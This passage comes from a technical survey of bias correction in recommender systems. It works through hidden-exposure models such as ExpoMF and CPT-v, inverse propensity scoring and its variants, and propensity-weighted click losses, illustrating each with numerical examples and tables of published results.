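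How concentrated consumption becomes also depends heavily on the algorithm. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of monthly retraining with eight algorithms, starting from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are equally popular and approaches 1 when a few items get almost all the purchases or plays. With SpectralCF on the Amazon data, the coefficient was 0.71 when users ignored the recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. Another algorithm, ItemKNN, increased purchases of mid-ranked and niche items. The effect on concentration was mild on the Last.fm data, and in both datasets concentration grew more slowly over time.

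Individual users' choices also became less varied over the two years, but this happened at every adoption rate tested, from never following the recommendations to always following them. The simulated users' own habits must therefore explain part of the narrowing.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang et al., 2019) studies a different loop, in which exposure changes what the user wants. In its simulation, the user becomes more interested in an item after clicking it and less interested after seeing it without clicking. The recommender showed five items at each of 5,000 steps. Every version except the one that chose items at random soon narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with clicks, including a version that was given the user's exact current interests at every step. That version had no missing feedback, so correcting for missing feedback would not prevent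 this kind of narrowing.

Improving a live recommender can, however, make consumption less concentrated. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a 60-day experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommender from the start of the test, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during it. The improvements increased overall viewing and shifted both recommendations and plays from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones.

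The experiment compares older algorithms with newer ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. All of the researchers also worked at Netflix. The experiment does show that a recommender trained on viewing it has influenced can become less concentrated on hits as engineers improve it. The least popular titles gained almost nothing, which the researchers attribute to those titles' small audiences and the little data they generate.

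## Treating exposure as a hidden variable to be inferred

Weighted matrix factorization gives every blank the same small weight. A developer could instead treat exposure as a hidden variable and use the log to estimate the probability that the user saw the item behind each blank. Blanks with a high probability would then count as evidence of dislike, and the others would count for little.

### Clicks as exposure times relevance

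Most methods of this kind assume, like the proof by Saito and colleagues, that users click exactly those relevant items they are exposed to. The usual formula for each user-item pair is then

P(click) = P(exposure) × P(relevance)

Multiplying the probability of exposure by the probability of relevance is correct only if exposure and relevance are independent for a given user and item. *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* (Xu, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) argues that this is rarely true unless the model's features include everything that affects both.

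In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the system shows the item to 40% of the half who would like it and 10% of the rest. If users click only when they see the item and like it, and always click when they do, the click rate is 20% and average exposure is 25%. A developer who knew both figures and applied the formula would estimate relevance at 20/25, or 80%, although only half the users want the item. The formula works within each group, but a developer can use it that way only if they can tell the groups apart.

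### Why clicks alone cannot separate the two

Even when independence holds, many pairs of values give the same click rate. Suppose a large group of similar users clicks an item 2% of the time.

| Exposure | Relevance | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% |
| 2% | 100% | 2% |

In the first row, almost nobody wanted the item even though everyone saw it, so the service should stop showing it. The last row describes an item that everyone wants but almost nobody has seen. More click data would make the 2% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which row is correct. Statisticians call a model like this unidentifiable because different parameter values fit the data equally well.

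Expectation-maximization (EM), the usual way to fit a model with hidden variables, alternates between estimating the hidden variables from the current parameters and refitting the parameters to those estimates. *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces* (De Leon-Martinez, Kveton and Moro, 2026) gives the update rules for a model of this form. Applying these rules to the group above leaves every row of the table unchanged, so the answer depends on the starting parameters.

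A developer therefore has to add assumptions, and some of the obvious ones are not enough. Matrix factorization assumes that relevance can be computed from a short list of numbers for each user and each item. But even one number per user and per item can produce a relevance of 1 everywhere, and a model can then fit any log by setting exposure equal to the click probability. Also assuming that exposure depends only on the item still leaves more than one solution, because doubling an item's exposure and halving all its numbers gives the same click probabilities, as long as the doubled exposure doesn't exceed 1. To choose between these solutions, the developer needs a further constraint, such as a prior on the size of the numbers, a particular probability distribution for clicks, or outside information about which users could have seen which items.

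Search engines have an easier version of the problem, because the same result can appear in different positions. If a result gets clicks 6% of the time in first place and 2% in third, users look at first place three times as often as third. Another result that has only appeared in third place and gets clicks 4% of the time must then be twice as relevant as the first result. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Identifiability Matters* that clicks determine relevance, up to a common scale factor, if and only if the positions form a single connected network, where two positions are linked if the same result has appeared in both.

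The theorem covers any factor that affects observation, not just position. In a recommender log where every user-item pair has its own exposure probability, no two points are connected. Giving each item one exposure probability for all users doesn't help either, because a user's interest in one item never appears with another item's exposure.

In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) study ranking models that add a position effect to a relevance score and convert the sum into a click probability. They show that such a model can approximately separate the two effects without seeing the same item in different positions, provided that items with similar features appear in different positions and relevance changes smoothly with those features. In simulations with a million search sessions and a ranking that never changed, models based on features recovered the position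 effects, but a model with a separate relevance value for each query-document pair did not.

### CPT-v

An early model for star ratings, CPT-v, lets the chance of observing a rating depend on the rating itself. Marlin and colleagues combined it with a mixture model, which divides users into groups and gives each group its own distribution of ratings for each song. If β_v is the probability that someone in the group would rate the song v, and μ_v is the chance that such a rating reaches the log, then

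P(a logged rating of v) = μ_v × β_v

P(blank) = Σ (1 − μ_v) × β_v, summed over the five rating values

With the values of μ_v estimated from the LaunchCast study, if a group were equally likely to give a song each of the five ratings, 66% of its logged ratings would be fives and 4% would be ones. CPT-v can recover the underlying even distribution from these skewed ratings.

Marlin and colleagues trained the model on about 218,000 ordinary ratings from 10,000 users and tested it on 50,000 ratings of randomly chosen songs. With μ fixed at the estimates above, its predictions were off by 0.71 stars on average. The same mixture model without CPT-v was off by 1.21 stars, so the correction cut the error by 41%. Adding groups to the uncorrected model improved its fit to the log but made its predictions for random songs slightly worse.

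However, estimating those values of μ had taken about 4,000 random ratings from 400 other participants, and the model couldn't extract the same information from the 218,000 logged ratings. When the researchers had the model learn μ from the log, the improvement was much smaller, even with a prior centred on the estimates from the random ratings. In the resulting solution, almost all the missing ratings were twos.

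### Exposure Matrix Factorization

Liang and colleagues developed Exposure Matrix Factorization (ExpoMF) for implicit feedback. It describes each cell of the click table as the result of four steps:

1. Each user and each item gets a list of numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero.
2. The user is exposed to the item with probability μ.
3. If exposed, the user produces a value from a normal distribution with mean x, the product of the two lists, and variance 1/λ.
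4. If not exposed, the user produces a 0.

The constant λ is the precision, and a higher value means that reactions stay closer to the predicted preference x. A click proves exposure. For a blank, exposure remains unknown, and the E-step of the EM algorithm estimates its probability with Bayes' rule:

p = μ × N(0 | x, 1/λ) / [μ × N(0 | x, 1/λ) + 1 − μ]

N(0 | x, 1/λ) = √(λ / 2π) × e^(−λx²/2)

The second line is the height of the normal curve at 0, which measures how well the user seeing the item and not clicking fits the predicted preference.

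With a prior exposure probability of 0.1 and a precision of 10, an unclicked item with a predicted preference of 0.9 gives a curve height of 0.022. The probability that the user saw the item is then p = 0.0022 / 0.9022, or about 0.2%. It is this low because the user would probably have clicked the item if they had seen it, so the missing click suggests they didn't see it. If the predicted preference is 0.1 instead, the height is 1.20 and p = 0.12 / 1.02, or about 12%.

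The second figure is higher than the 10% prior, which can't be right. An unseen item is always blank, so a blank can never make exposure more likely. This happens because the height of a normal curve is a density, which can exceed 1, and not a probability. At this precision, it exceeds 1 whenever the predicted preference is between about −0.22 and 0.22. *Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems without Biased Variance Control* (2023) gives the formula for the product model, where γ is the probability of relevance:

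p = μ(1 − γ) / (1 − μγ)

| Predicted preference | Exposure probability in ExpoMF | Exposure probability in the product model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 11.8% | 9.1% |

The effect also appears in real data. One listener in the study had played only songs by Radiohead and Interpol, and for most other songs ExpoMF raised the exposure probability above its prior. Liang and colleagues took this as a sign that the listener didn't want those songs. That is plausible, but the fact that the listener never played them can't be evidence that the listener had come across them.

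The M-step then refits the users' and items' numbers by least squares, with a penalty that keeps them small. Each click has weight 1 and each blank has weight p. In the earlier example of an unplayed Radiohead track, one uncorrected training step lowered the prediction from 0.8 to 0.6. With the same prior and precision as above, the blank would have weight 0.006, and the same step would lower the prediction only to 0.799.

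The M-step also updates the exposure prior μ. In the basic version, each item has one μ for all users, and its new value is roughly the average of p across users, with p set to 1 for users who clicked. Items with many clicks therefore get high exposure priors. The two steps repeat until performance on a validation set stops improving.

Liang and colleagues found the results highly sensitive to the choice of μ, so they also tried to predict it from outside information. For restaurants and other venues, they grouped venues by location and learned which areas each user tends to visit. A New Yorker's failure to visit a New York restaurant is then stronger evidence of a lack of interest than their failure to visit one in Las Vegas. For scientific papers, they used topics extracted from the text. The basic model gave a machine-learning researcher and a computer-systems researcher about the same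 chance of having seen a well-known machine-learning paper, while the version with topics gave the machine-learning researcher a higher chance.

### Results on four datasets

Liang and colleagues compared ExpoMF with weighted matrix factorization on song plays, bookmarked papers, venue check-ins and clicks on preprints. The table shows NDCG, a ranking score computed here on the top 100 items. It weights hits near the top of the list more heavily and equals 1 for a perfect ranking.

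| Dataset | Weighted matrix factorization | ExpoMF | ExpoMF with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste Profile (songs) | 0.255 | 0.263 | – |
| Mendeley (bookmarked papers) | 0.149 | 0.159 | 0.165 (text topics) |
| Gowalla (venue check-ins) | 0.118 | 0.116 | 0.125 (locations) |
| arXiv (preprints) | 0.154 | 0.157 | – |

The basic model made little difference, and on Gowalla it was slightly worse on all four measures. With locations added, it was better on all four. Location is also the most convincing of the tie-breaking assumptions, since distance clearly limits which venues people come across. But distance can also affect preferences, because people may know about a distant restaurant and not want to travel.

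These scores don't show that ExpoMF estimates exposure correctly. For each dataset, the researchers hid 20% of the clicks for testing and 10% for tuning, and the hidden clicks looked like blanks during training. One fan of Florence and the Machine had a blank for the band's popular song "Dog Days Are Over", which ExpoMF attributed to lack of exposure. But the song was among the hidden plays, so the listener had heard it. The estimate was wrong about exposure but useful for the test, because it kept the model from treating a hidden play as a dislike. A model can do well on this test by giving less weight to blanks for items similar to those the user clicked, whatever the reason for the blanks.

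Liang and colleagues also used the fitted model to rank items, both by predicted preference alone and by that preference multiplied by the exposure probability. The first method worked better when the model had no covariates, and the second worked better when it did. The second method predicts clicks under the old pattern of exposure, which is what the held-out clicks measure, but it ranks an item lower when the user is unlikely to have come across it.

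### Is ExpoMF's training loss biased?

Saito and colleagues object that ExpoMF minimizes the wrong loss even when its exposure probabilities are correct. They want to minimize the average loss over all user-item pairs, calculated as if the relevance of every item to every user were known. They derive the expected value of ExpoMF's weighted loss and conclude that it matches this average only if every user is certain to see every item. Because ExpoMF gives more weight to user-item pairs with high exposure, they expect it to predict poorly for items that users rarely see.

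Their derivation gives a pair the same weight whether or not the user clicked. In ExpoMF, a click has weight 1 and a blank has weight p, and this changes the result. If θ is the true probability of exposure and γ the true probability of relevance, a click occurs with probability θγ. A blank occurs with probability 1 − θγ and, under the product model, has weight θ(1 − γ) / (1 − θγ). The expected loss for the pair is therefore

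θγ × (loss for a click) + θ(1 − γ) × (loss for a blank) = θ × (target loss)

Multiplying a pair's loss by θ doesn't change which prediction minimizes it, so the best prediction for the pair is still its true relevance. The earlier example of two items, in which weighted matrix factorization ranked the wrong one first, illustrates this:

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who want it, out of 1,000 | 500 | 200 |
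| Share of users who see it | 10% | 80% |
| Clicks, with weight 1 each | 50 | 160 |
| Blanks | 950 | 840 |
| Weight of each blank | 0.053 | 0.762 |
| Total weight of the blanks | 50 | 640 |
| Clicks as a share of total weight | 50% | 20% |

The weighted shares equal the true relevance of each item, so item A now comes first. But item A has a total weight of only 100, compared with 800 for item B. A matrix factorization model with too few parameters to fit both items would fit item A less accurately, so the objection still applies, though less strongly. Hager and colleagues prove a similar result for their ranking models. The old ranking policy does no harm if the model is identifiable and can represent users' behaviour exactly, but it can make the model's errors worse if the model can't represent that behaviour exactly.

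This defence also assumes that the exposure probabilities are correct, which clicks alone can't guarantee. If the developer started with 5% exposure and 100% relevance for item A, every blank would have a weight of zero, the weighted share would be 100%, and the solution would fit the 50 clicks equally well. ExpoMF's normal curve adds another error because its weights differ from those of the product model.

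Saito and colleagues tested ExpoMF on Yahoo! R3, using the ratings of random songs to measure relevance. ExpoMF beat weighted matrix factorization in every comparison. Their own method, which weights clicks by estimated exposure, scored 20.4% higher than ExpoMF on a ranking measure for the top five songs. For the less popular half of the songs, where ExpoMF should do worst if the objection is right, their method scored higher on the top five, but ExpoMF was better at choosing the single top song.

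### Later models of hidden exposure

ExpoMF estimates a separate exposure probability for every user-item pair, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) identify as a practical problem in *SamWalker++*. In the song dataset above, that means estimating about 5 billion probabilities from 14 million user-song pairs with a play. They argue that the weights can drift towards 1 for clicked items and 0 for unclicked ones, leaving the model with almost no negative examples. This corresponds to the last row of the 2% table, where everyone wants the item and only those who clicked have seen it.

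SamWalker++ estimates a user's exposure from what similar users have consumed. It links users who share items or belong to the same inferred community, and passes information about exposure along those links. This greatly reduces the number of parameters and limits how far the weights drift. But similar users also tend to have similar tastes, so an item's popularity among them may reflect shared taste as well as shared exposure.

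Xu and colleagues train the recommender against a second model instead of trying to recover the true exposure probabilities. The second model is trained to find the exposure probabilities that maximize the recommender's loss, with a penalty that keeps them close to an estimate of how the old system chose items. The recommender should then perform reasonably under any exposure pattern near that estimate, but the developer still has to supply the estimate and decide how far the probabilities can move from it.

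*Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) drops the assumption that exposure and relevance are independent. Its model has one unrecorded factor that affects exposure and another that affects preference, and allows the two to be correlated. It estimates the correlation without randomized data by assuming that the factors are normally distributed, so the correction depends on the shape of a distribution that cannot be observed directly.

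Measuring exposure removes much of the need for such assumptions. De Leon-Martinez and colleagues studied carousels, the rows of items that users can swipe through on streaming sites, and used eye tracking to record which positions people looked at. Items without a click can then be separated into those the user looked at and those the user didn't. The model that used this information predicted clicks better than the others they tested, and its estimates of where people look were closest to the eye-tracking data. Among the models trained only on clicks, fitting the clicks well did not guarantee realistic estimates of what users had looked at.

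## Weighting each reaction by its chance of being observed

Hidden-exposure models estimate what each blank means. A developer can instead ignore the blanks and give extra weight to the kinds of reactions that rarely reach the log. If only one in ten dislikes of an item reaches the log, each logged dislike can count as ten.

### Inverse propensity scoring

The propensity of a user-item pair is the probability that the log contains the user's reaction to the item. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) divides each logged reaction by its propensity, adds up the results, and divides by the number of pairs, including the blank ones:

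IPS estimate = (1/N) Σ O × r / p

Here N is the number of pairs, r is the reaction, p is its propensity, and O is 1 if the reaction is in the log and 0 otherwise. Blanks contribute zero, so the developer needs propensities only for the reactions in the log.

The expected value of O is p, which gives a two-line proof that the estimate is unbiased:

E[(1/N) Σ O × r / p] = (1/N) Σ E[O] × r / p

= (1/N) Σ p × r / p = (1/N) Σ r

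The last expression is the true mean. The proof requires every propensity to be correct. Each must also be greater than zero, because weighting can't make up for a reaction that has no chance of being observed. The proof doesn't require observations to be independent of each other.

In the example of 1,000 users, those who would rate the item 5 have a propensity of 0.4 and those who would rate it 1 have a propensity of 0.1. The weights are therefore 2.5 and 10, and the estimate from the 250 logged ratings is

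(200 × 2.5 × 5 + 50 × 10 × 1) / 1,000 = 3

The unweighted average was 4.2. The same weights also correct a model's measured error. Predicting 4.2 for everyone had a lower unweighted error on held-out ratings than predicting 3. After weighting, the mean squared error computed from the log is 5.44 for predicting 4.2 and 4.00 for predicting 3, the same as the errors over all 1,000 users.

### The cost of large weights

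An unbiased estimate is right on average over all the logs that the service could have collected, but the developer has only one of them. If observations are independent, the variance of the IPS estimate is

(1/N²) Σ r² × (1 − p) / p

In the example, the variance is (500 × 25 × 1.5 + 500 × 1 × 9) / 1,000² = 0.023, so the standard deviation is about 0.15. The estimate would fall between 2.85 and 3.15 for most logs.

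Suppose the recommender gets better at avoiding people who dislike the item, and their propensity falls from 0.1 to 0.001. Each of their ratings gets a weight of 1,000, but the log contains only half a rating from them on average. In 61% of logs there are none, and the estimate is about 2.5. A single one-star rating raises the estimate to about 3.5. The average over all logs is still 3, but the standard deviation rises to 0.72, and very few logs give an estimate close to 3.

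Clipping caps the weights. With a cap of 100, a one-star rating adds 0.1 to the estimate instead of 1, and the standard deviation falls to 0.15. The expected estimate also falls, to 2.55, because the 500 users who dislike the item now count as 50. Clipping is worthwhile here because it reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error from 0.72 to 0.48. With 100 times as many users, clipping would increase the error, because the standard deviation of the unclipped estimate would be only 0.07, while the clipped estimate would still be too low by 0.45 on average.

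Self-normalized IPS (SNIPS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of pairs:

SNIPS estimate = Σ (O × r / p) / Σ (O / p)

The weights add up to N on average, but their sum varies from log to log. If all 1,000 users would rate an item 4 and the propensities were the original ones, this variation alone would give the IPS estimate a standard deviation of 0.29, while SNIPS would give exactly 4 for every log.

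*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) identifies IPS with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator of 1952 and SNIPS with the Hájek estimator of 1971. It attributes the popularity of SNIPS to its effectiveness and lack of parameters to tune, but argues for an additive correction instead. This correction subtracts b × [(1/N) Σ (O / p) − 1] from the IPS estimate, where b is a constant. The bracketed term is zero on average, so the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed b.

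The table compares these estimates for the example, where the true mean is 3. Each cell gives the expected estimate and its standard deviation.

| Estimate | Dislikers' propensity 0.1 | Dislikers' propensity 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average | 4.20 ± 0.09 | 4.99 ± 0.01 |
| IPS | 3.00 ± 0.15 | 3.00 ± 0.72 |
| IPS with weights capped at 100 | 3.00 ± 0.15 | 2.55 ± 0.15 |
| SNIPS | 3.01 ± 0.14 | 3.90 ± 1.38 |
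| IPS with additive correction, b = 1 | 3.00 ± 0.11 | 3.00 ± 0.11 |

Of the four weighted estimates, SNIPS has the largest typical error in the harder case. When the log contains only fives, its estimate is 5 whatever the weights are. Its bias disappears as the log grows, but this log is too small for that. The additive correction does so well because everyone who rarely reaches the log would give a rating of 1, and b happens to be 1. A developer would normally have to estimate a good value of b from the data.

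### Recommendation as treatment

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied propensity weighting to both the evaluation and the training of recommenders. They compared showing someone an item to giving a patient a drug. Hospital records contain the outcomes of the treatments patients received, and researchers want to know what would have happened under other treatments. The propensities are known if the service chooses at random what to show, but they have to be estimated if users choose what to watch and rate.

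The researchers first tested the method on data where they knew every rating. They started with 100,000 MovieLens ratings of 1,683 films and used matrix factorization to fill in the rest of the table. The filled-in ratings were too high, so the researchers lowered them to match a more realistic distribution. They then hid 95% of the table. Ratings of 4 and 5 had the highest propensity, and each star below 4 divided it by four, so a one-star rating was 1/64 as likely to stay visible as a four-star one.

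They evaluated several deliberately flawed predictors. One was correct except that it predicted 5 for some films the user would rate 1. Another made the same number of mistakes, but on films the user would rate 4. The table shows the mean absolute error, in stars, averaged over 50 random samples of visible ratings.

| Predictor | True error | Unweighted estimate | IPS estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
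| Predicts 5 for some true 1s | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Predicts 5 for some true 4s | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The unweighted estimate favours the worse predictor by a wide margin because the first predictor's four-star mistakes fall on ratings that are almost never visible, while the second's one-star mistakes fall on ratings that are visible much more often than average.

Recommendation quality was also measured by adding up the ratings of the top 50 recommendations, with less weight for lower positions. Unweighted estimates of this sum were five times too high for the first predictor and six times too high for the second, while the IPS estimates were within 1% of the true values.

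The conditions favoured IPS, because the researchers knew the exact propensities and each sample had about 79,000 visible ratings. The standard deviation of the IPS error estimate was only 0.007 for the first predictor. SNIPS reduced the standard deviation of the error estimates for some predictors, but made little difference to the estimates of recommendation quality.

Schnabel and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the IPS estimate can be from the truth. If observations are independent, then with probability 1 − η the difference is at most

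(1/N) × √[½ ln(2/η) × Σ (r / p)²]

For the 1,000 users and a probability of 95%, this gives 0.49 with the original propensities. When the dislikers' propensity is 0.001, it gives 30, which is too large to be useful on a five-star scale.

### Weighted matrix factorization

To train a model on ratings, Schnabel and colleagues minimize

Σ (r − x)² / p + λ × (sum of the squares of the users' and items' numbers)

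The first sum covers only the logged ratings. The prediction x is the dot product of the user's and the item's lists of numbers, plus an adjustment for how high the user's and the item's ratings tend to be. The constant λ keeps the numbers small. If all propensities are equal, the method is ordinary matrix factorization, so a developer can adapt existing software by adding a weight to each rating.

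Replacing IPS with SNIPS wouldn't change which predictions have the lowest estimated error, because the sum of the weights doesn't depend on the predictions. But when a developer trains a policy for choosing items, the weights do change with the policy. In that setting, *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* shows that plain IPS can overfit to the propensities and that self-normalization avoids the problem.

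The researchers then trained on the ordinary ratings in Yahoo! R3 and Coat and tested on the ratings of randomly chosen items.

| Method | Mean squared error, Yahoo! R3 | Mean squared error, Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted matrix factorization | 1.891 | 1.202 |
| Weighted matrix factorization | 0.989 | 1.093 |
| Model that fits ratings and missingness together | 2.175 | 1.214 |

Weighting reduced the error by 48% on Yahoo! R3 and by 9% on Coat. On Yahoo! R3, it also beat the best published squared error, 1.115, which came from the CPT-v approach described earlier. CPT-v still had the lower mean absolute error, 0.770 stars compared with 0.810.

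On Yahoo! R3, the weighted model relied on data that the unweighted model didn't have. To estimate the propensities, the researchers used 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to measure how common each rating value is when listeners don't choose the songs. They tested on the other 95%. For Coat, they used no random ratings and estimated the propensities from features such as the shopper's age, the type of coat and whether the shop promoted it. The improvement on Coat may therefore be smaller because the propensity estimates were weaker, as well as because the ratings were less biased.

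On Yahoo! R3, the propensity of a rating depended only on its value. With the propensities that Marlin and colleagues estimated for LaunchCast, a one-star rating would count sixteen times as much as a five-star one. Some of the improvement probably comes from lowering predictions overall, which reduces squared error on randomly chosen songs. But lowering every prediction by the same amount wouldn't change which songs the system recommends.

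### A weighted loss for clicks

With star ratings, a developer can give extra weight to a logged dislike. A click log has no dislikes to weight, only clicks and blanks. Saito and colleagues adapted IPS to this case, again assuming that users click exactly those relevant items they are exposed to. The propensity is then θ, the probability of exposure. If L₁ is the loss when the item is relevant and L₀ is the loss when it isn't, they minimize

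(1/N) Σ [(Y/θ) × L₁ + (1 − Y/θ) × L₀]

where Y is 1 for a click and 0 for a blank. If γ is the probability of relevance, the expected value of Y is θγ, so the expected value of Y/θ is γ. Substituting it gives

(1/N) Σ [γ × L₁ + (1 − γ) × L₀]

This is the average loss the developer would calculate if they knew the true relevance of every pair, so the click loss is unbiased when the exposure probabilities are correct and non-zero.

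In the earlier example, users clicked item A 50 times at 10% exposure and item B 160 times at 80% exposure. The loss counts these as 50/0.1 = 500 and 160/0.8 = 200 relevant pairs, which matches the number of users who want each item. Unlike ExpoMF, it also gives both items the same total weight, so it doesn't push a model with too few parameters to fit the rarely seen item less accurately.

### Why a weight can be negative

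A blank has weight 0 on L₁ and weight 1 on L₀, so it counts as a dislike. For item A, this is wrong for the 450 users who want the item but never saw it. The weights on clicks correct the total. At 10% exposure, each click has weight 10 on L₁ and 1 − 10 = −9 on L₀, so the 50 clicks subtract 450 from the 950 blanks. This leaves 500, the correct number of users who don't want the item. The weight on L₀ is negative for every click with an exposure probability below 1.

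The totals are correct, but the loss for a single clicked pair can behave strangely. With squared error, the click loss for any pair equals

(x − Y/θ)² + a term that doesn't depend on the prediction x

The training target is therefore 10 for each click on item A and 0 for each blank. Over many similar users, these targets average to the correct relevance of 0.5. But a model flexible enough to fit each user separately would predict 10 for the users who clicked, although a probability can't exceed 1.

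With logarithmic loss, which is common for clicks, the total has no lower limit, because L₀ has a negative weight and grows without bound as the prediction for a clicked pair approaches 1. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, describe the same problem in classifiers trained on positive and unlabelled examples. When the model is very flexible, its training loss goes negative and it overfits seriously. They replace the loss with one that can't go negative but is no longer unbiased.

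The weights also increase the variance. Saito and colleagues show that each pair contributes γ × (1/θ − γ) × (L₁ − L₀)² to the variance of the total loss. With relevance at 50%, the factor in front of (L₁ − L₀)² is 0.25 when everyone sees the item and 4.75 when 10% do. Saito and colleagues therefore clip the propensities, replacing every θ below a chosen minimum M with M. This lowers the variance but biases the estimates for the least-exposed items only. With M = 0.1, an item that 2% of users see gets an estimated relevance one-fifth of its true value.

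### Tests of the click loss

Saito and colleagues first tested the unclipped loss on simulated clicks with known exposure and relevance, again based on MovieLens ratings. They made exposure more uneven in steps, and the weighted model outperformed an unweighted one at every step. When exposure was most even, the weighted model's rankings were close to those of a model trained on the true relevance. Its advantage was smallest when exposure was most uneven, even though there was then the most bias to correct. The researchers attribute this to high variance.

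On Yahoo! R3, the researchers counted ratings of 4 and 5 as relevant and estimated each song's exposure from its popularity. They used the clipped loss and chose its settings with a SNIPS estimate of ranking quality, because their validation data came from the biased log. The 20.4% improvement over ExpoMF described earlier was in discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which gives more credit for relevant songs near the top of the ranking. For the top five songs, recall improved by 9.6% and mean average precision by 26.6%.

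For the less popular half of the songs, the improvements over the best competing method were 11.8%, 6.4% and 11.2%. Saito and colleagues suggest that ExpoMF may have been better at picking the top song among these because their own propensities were too simple, giving a song the same chance of exposure for every listener, regardless of how active the listener was.

In *Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, Ren, Tang and colleagues (2023) retested the click loss with a different way of turning ratings into clicks and found much smaller gains. They also tested two pairwise methods with propensity weights. The table shows DCG for the top five items, averaged over 50 runs. Rare songs are those with fewer than 100 training clicks.

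| Method | Yahoo! R3, all songs | Yahoo! R3, rare songs | Coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorization (one weight for all clicks) | 0.096 | 0.053 | 0.124 |
| Click loss with propensities | 0.099 | 0.055 | 0.125 |
| BPR, no propensities | 0.104 | 0.057 | 0.121 |
| UBPR (pairwise, with propensities) | 0.107 | 0.062 | 0.127 |
| UPL (pairwise, with propensities) | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.129 |

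On Yahoo! R3, the click loss was 2.6% better than weighted matrix factorization overall and 3.0% better on rare songs. BPR, which does not correct for exposure, beat the click loss both overall and on rare songs. Training on pairs of items mattered more in this dataset than correcting the single-item loss, though BPR came last on Coat.

UBPR gives each ordered pair of items the weight (Y_i/θ_i) × (1 − Y_j/θ_j). If a user clicked both items and each had a 10% chance of being exposed, the weight is 10 × (−9) = −90. In practice, UBPR limits how negative the loss can go. Without this limit, it did slightly worse than BPR on Yahoo! R3 for the top five songs.

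UPL, the method that Ren and colleagues propose, uses only pairs in which the user clicked item i and didn't click item j. Its weight is

(1/θ_i) × (1 − γ_j) / (1 − θ_j γ_j)

This weight can't be negative or exceed 1/θ_i. Like ExpoMF's weight for a blank, it is low when item j is probably relevant. To calculate it, UPL uses relevance estimates from a model trained with the click loss, so errors in that model carry over into the weight.

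### Weighted linear autoencoders

*Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (Onishi, Hayashi and Kamigaito, 2025) applies propensity weights to linear autoencoders, simple models that often rival deep neural networks. One of these, EASE, learns a table of similarities between items and scores an item for a user by adding up its similarities to everything the user has clicked. EASE excludes each item's similarity to itself, because otherwise it could reproduce the log without learning anything.

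The weighted version trains the model to predict 1/θ for a click and 0 for a blank, as the click loss does with squared error. For EASE, the solution is the ordinary similarity table with each item's column multiplied by that item's weight. A developer can therefore change the weights without retraining the model.

Onishi and colleagues argue that the usual weights, based on a power of an item's popularity, penalize popular items too much. They calculate the propensity of an item with n clicks as

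θ = σ(a + b × ln(n + 1))

where σ is the function that BPR uses to turn a score difference into a probability. The constant b controls how much popularity matters, and a makes the propensity 0.5 halfway between the least and most popular items on a logarithmic scale. The table shows the weights for a hypothetical catalogue whose items have between 0 and 9,999 clicks, with b = 0.5. The power-law propensity is the square root of an item's clicks divided by those of the most popular item.

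| Clicks on the item | Power-law weight | Weight with the new formula |
|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 99 | 10 | 2 |
| 0 | no finite weight | 11 |

The next table shows results for EASE on a MovieLens dataset with about 137,000 users and 20,000 films. Accuracy is NDCG for the top 100 films, and coverage is the share of all films that appear in at least one user's top 100.

| Weights | Accuracy | Coverage |
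|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 21.3% |
| Power law | 0.314 | 98.9% |
| Power law, capped at 10 | 0.338 | 31.5% |
| New formula | 0.422 | 71.3% |

The new weights more than tripled coverage with no loss of accuracy. On Netflix data, they also raised coverage from 49% to 85% and left accuracy almost unchanged. Capping the power-law weights removed most of the added coverage and recovered little of the lost accuracy.

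The researchers measured accuracy on held-out interactions from the same log, so the accuracy results reflect the old pattern of exposure. They also chose b to increase coverage without noticeably reducing accuracy, rather than to match any measured exposure. The results are good evidence that EASE can recommend a wider range of films and still predict logged behaviour, but they don't show that its scores are closer to true relevance.

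### Removing the negative term

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting*, avoid negative weights by choosing a different loss. They convert each user's scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across all items, using the softmax function, and minimize

−Σ (Y/θ) × ln s

where s is the item's share of the user's total probability. L₀ is zero in this loss, so its negative weight has no effect. The model still learns to score some items lower, because raising one item's share reduces the others'.

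Large weights remain a problem, so the researchers also smooth the propensities by mixing each one with the average propensity across items. If an item has a propensity of 0.001 and the average is 0.1, an equal mixture gives 0.0505, and the weight falls from 1,000 to about 20. Unlike clipping, smoothing also changes the weights of popular items. Training starts with equal weights for all items and gradually moves towards the full propensity weights.

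The table shows NDCG for the top 20 items with matrix factorization, along with the number of training clicks on each dataset's most popular item.

| Dataset | Most clicks on one item | No weights | IPS | Clipped IPS | Smoothed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books | 1,170 | 0.0651 | 0.0680 | 0.0776 | 0.0834 |
| Google Local | 360 | 0.1091 | 0.1112 | 0.1177 | 0.1233 |
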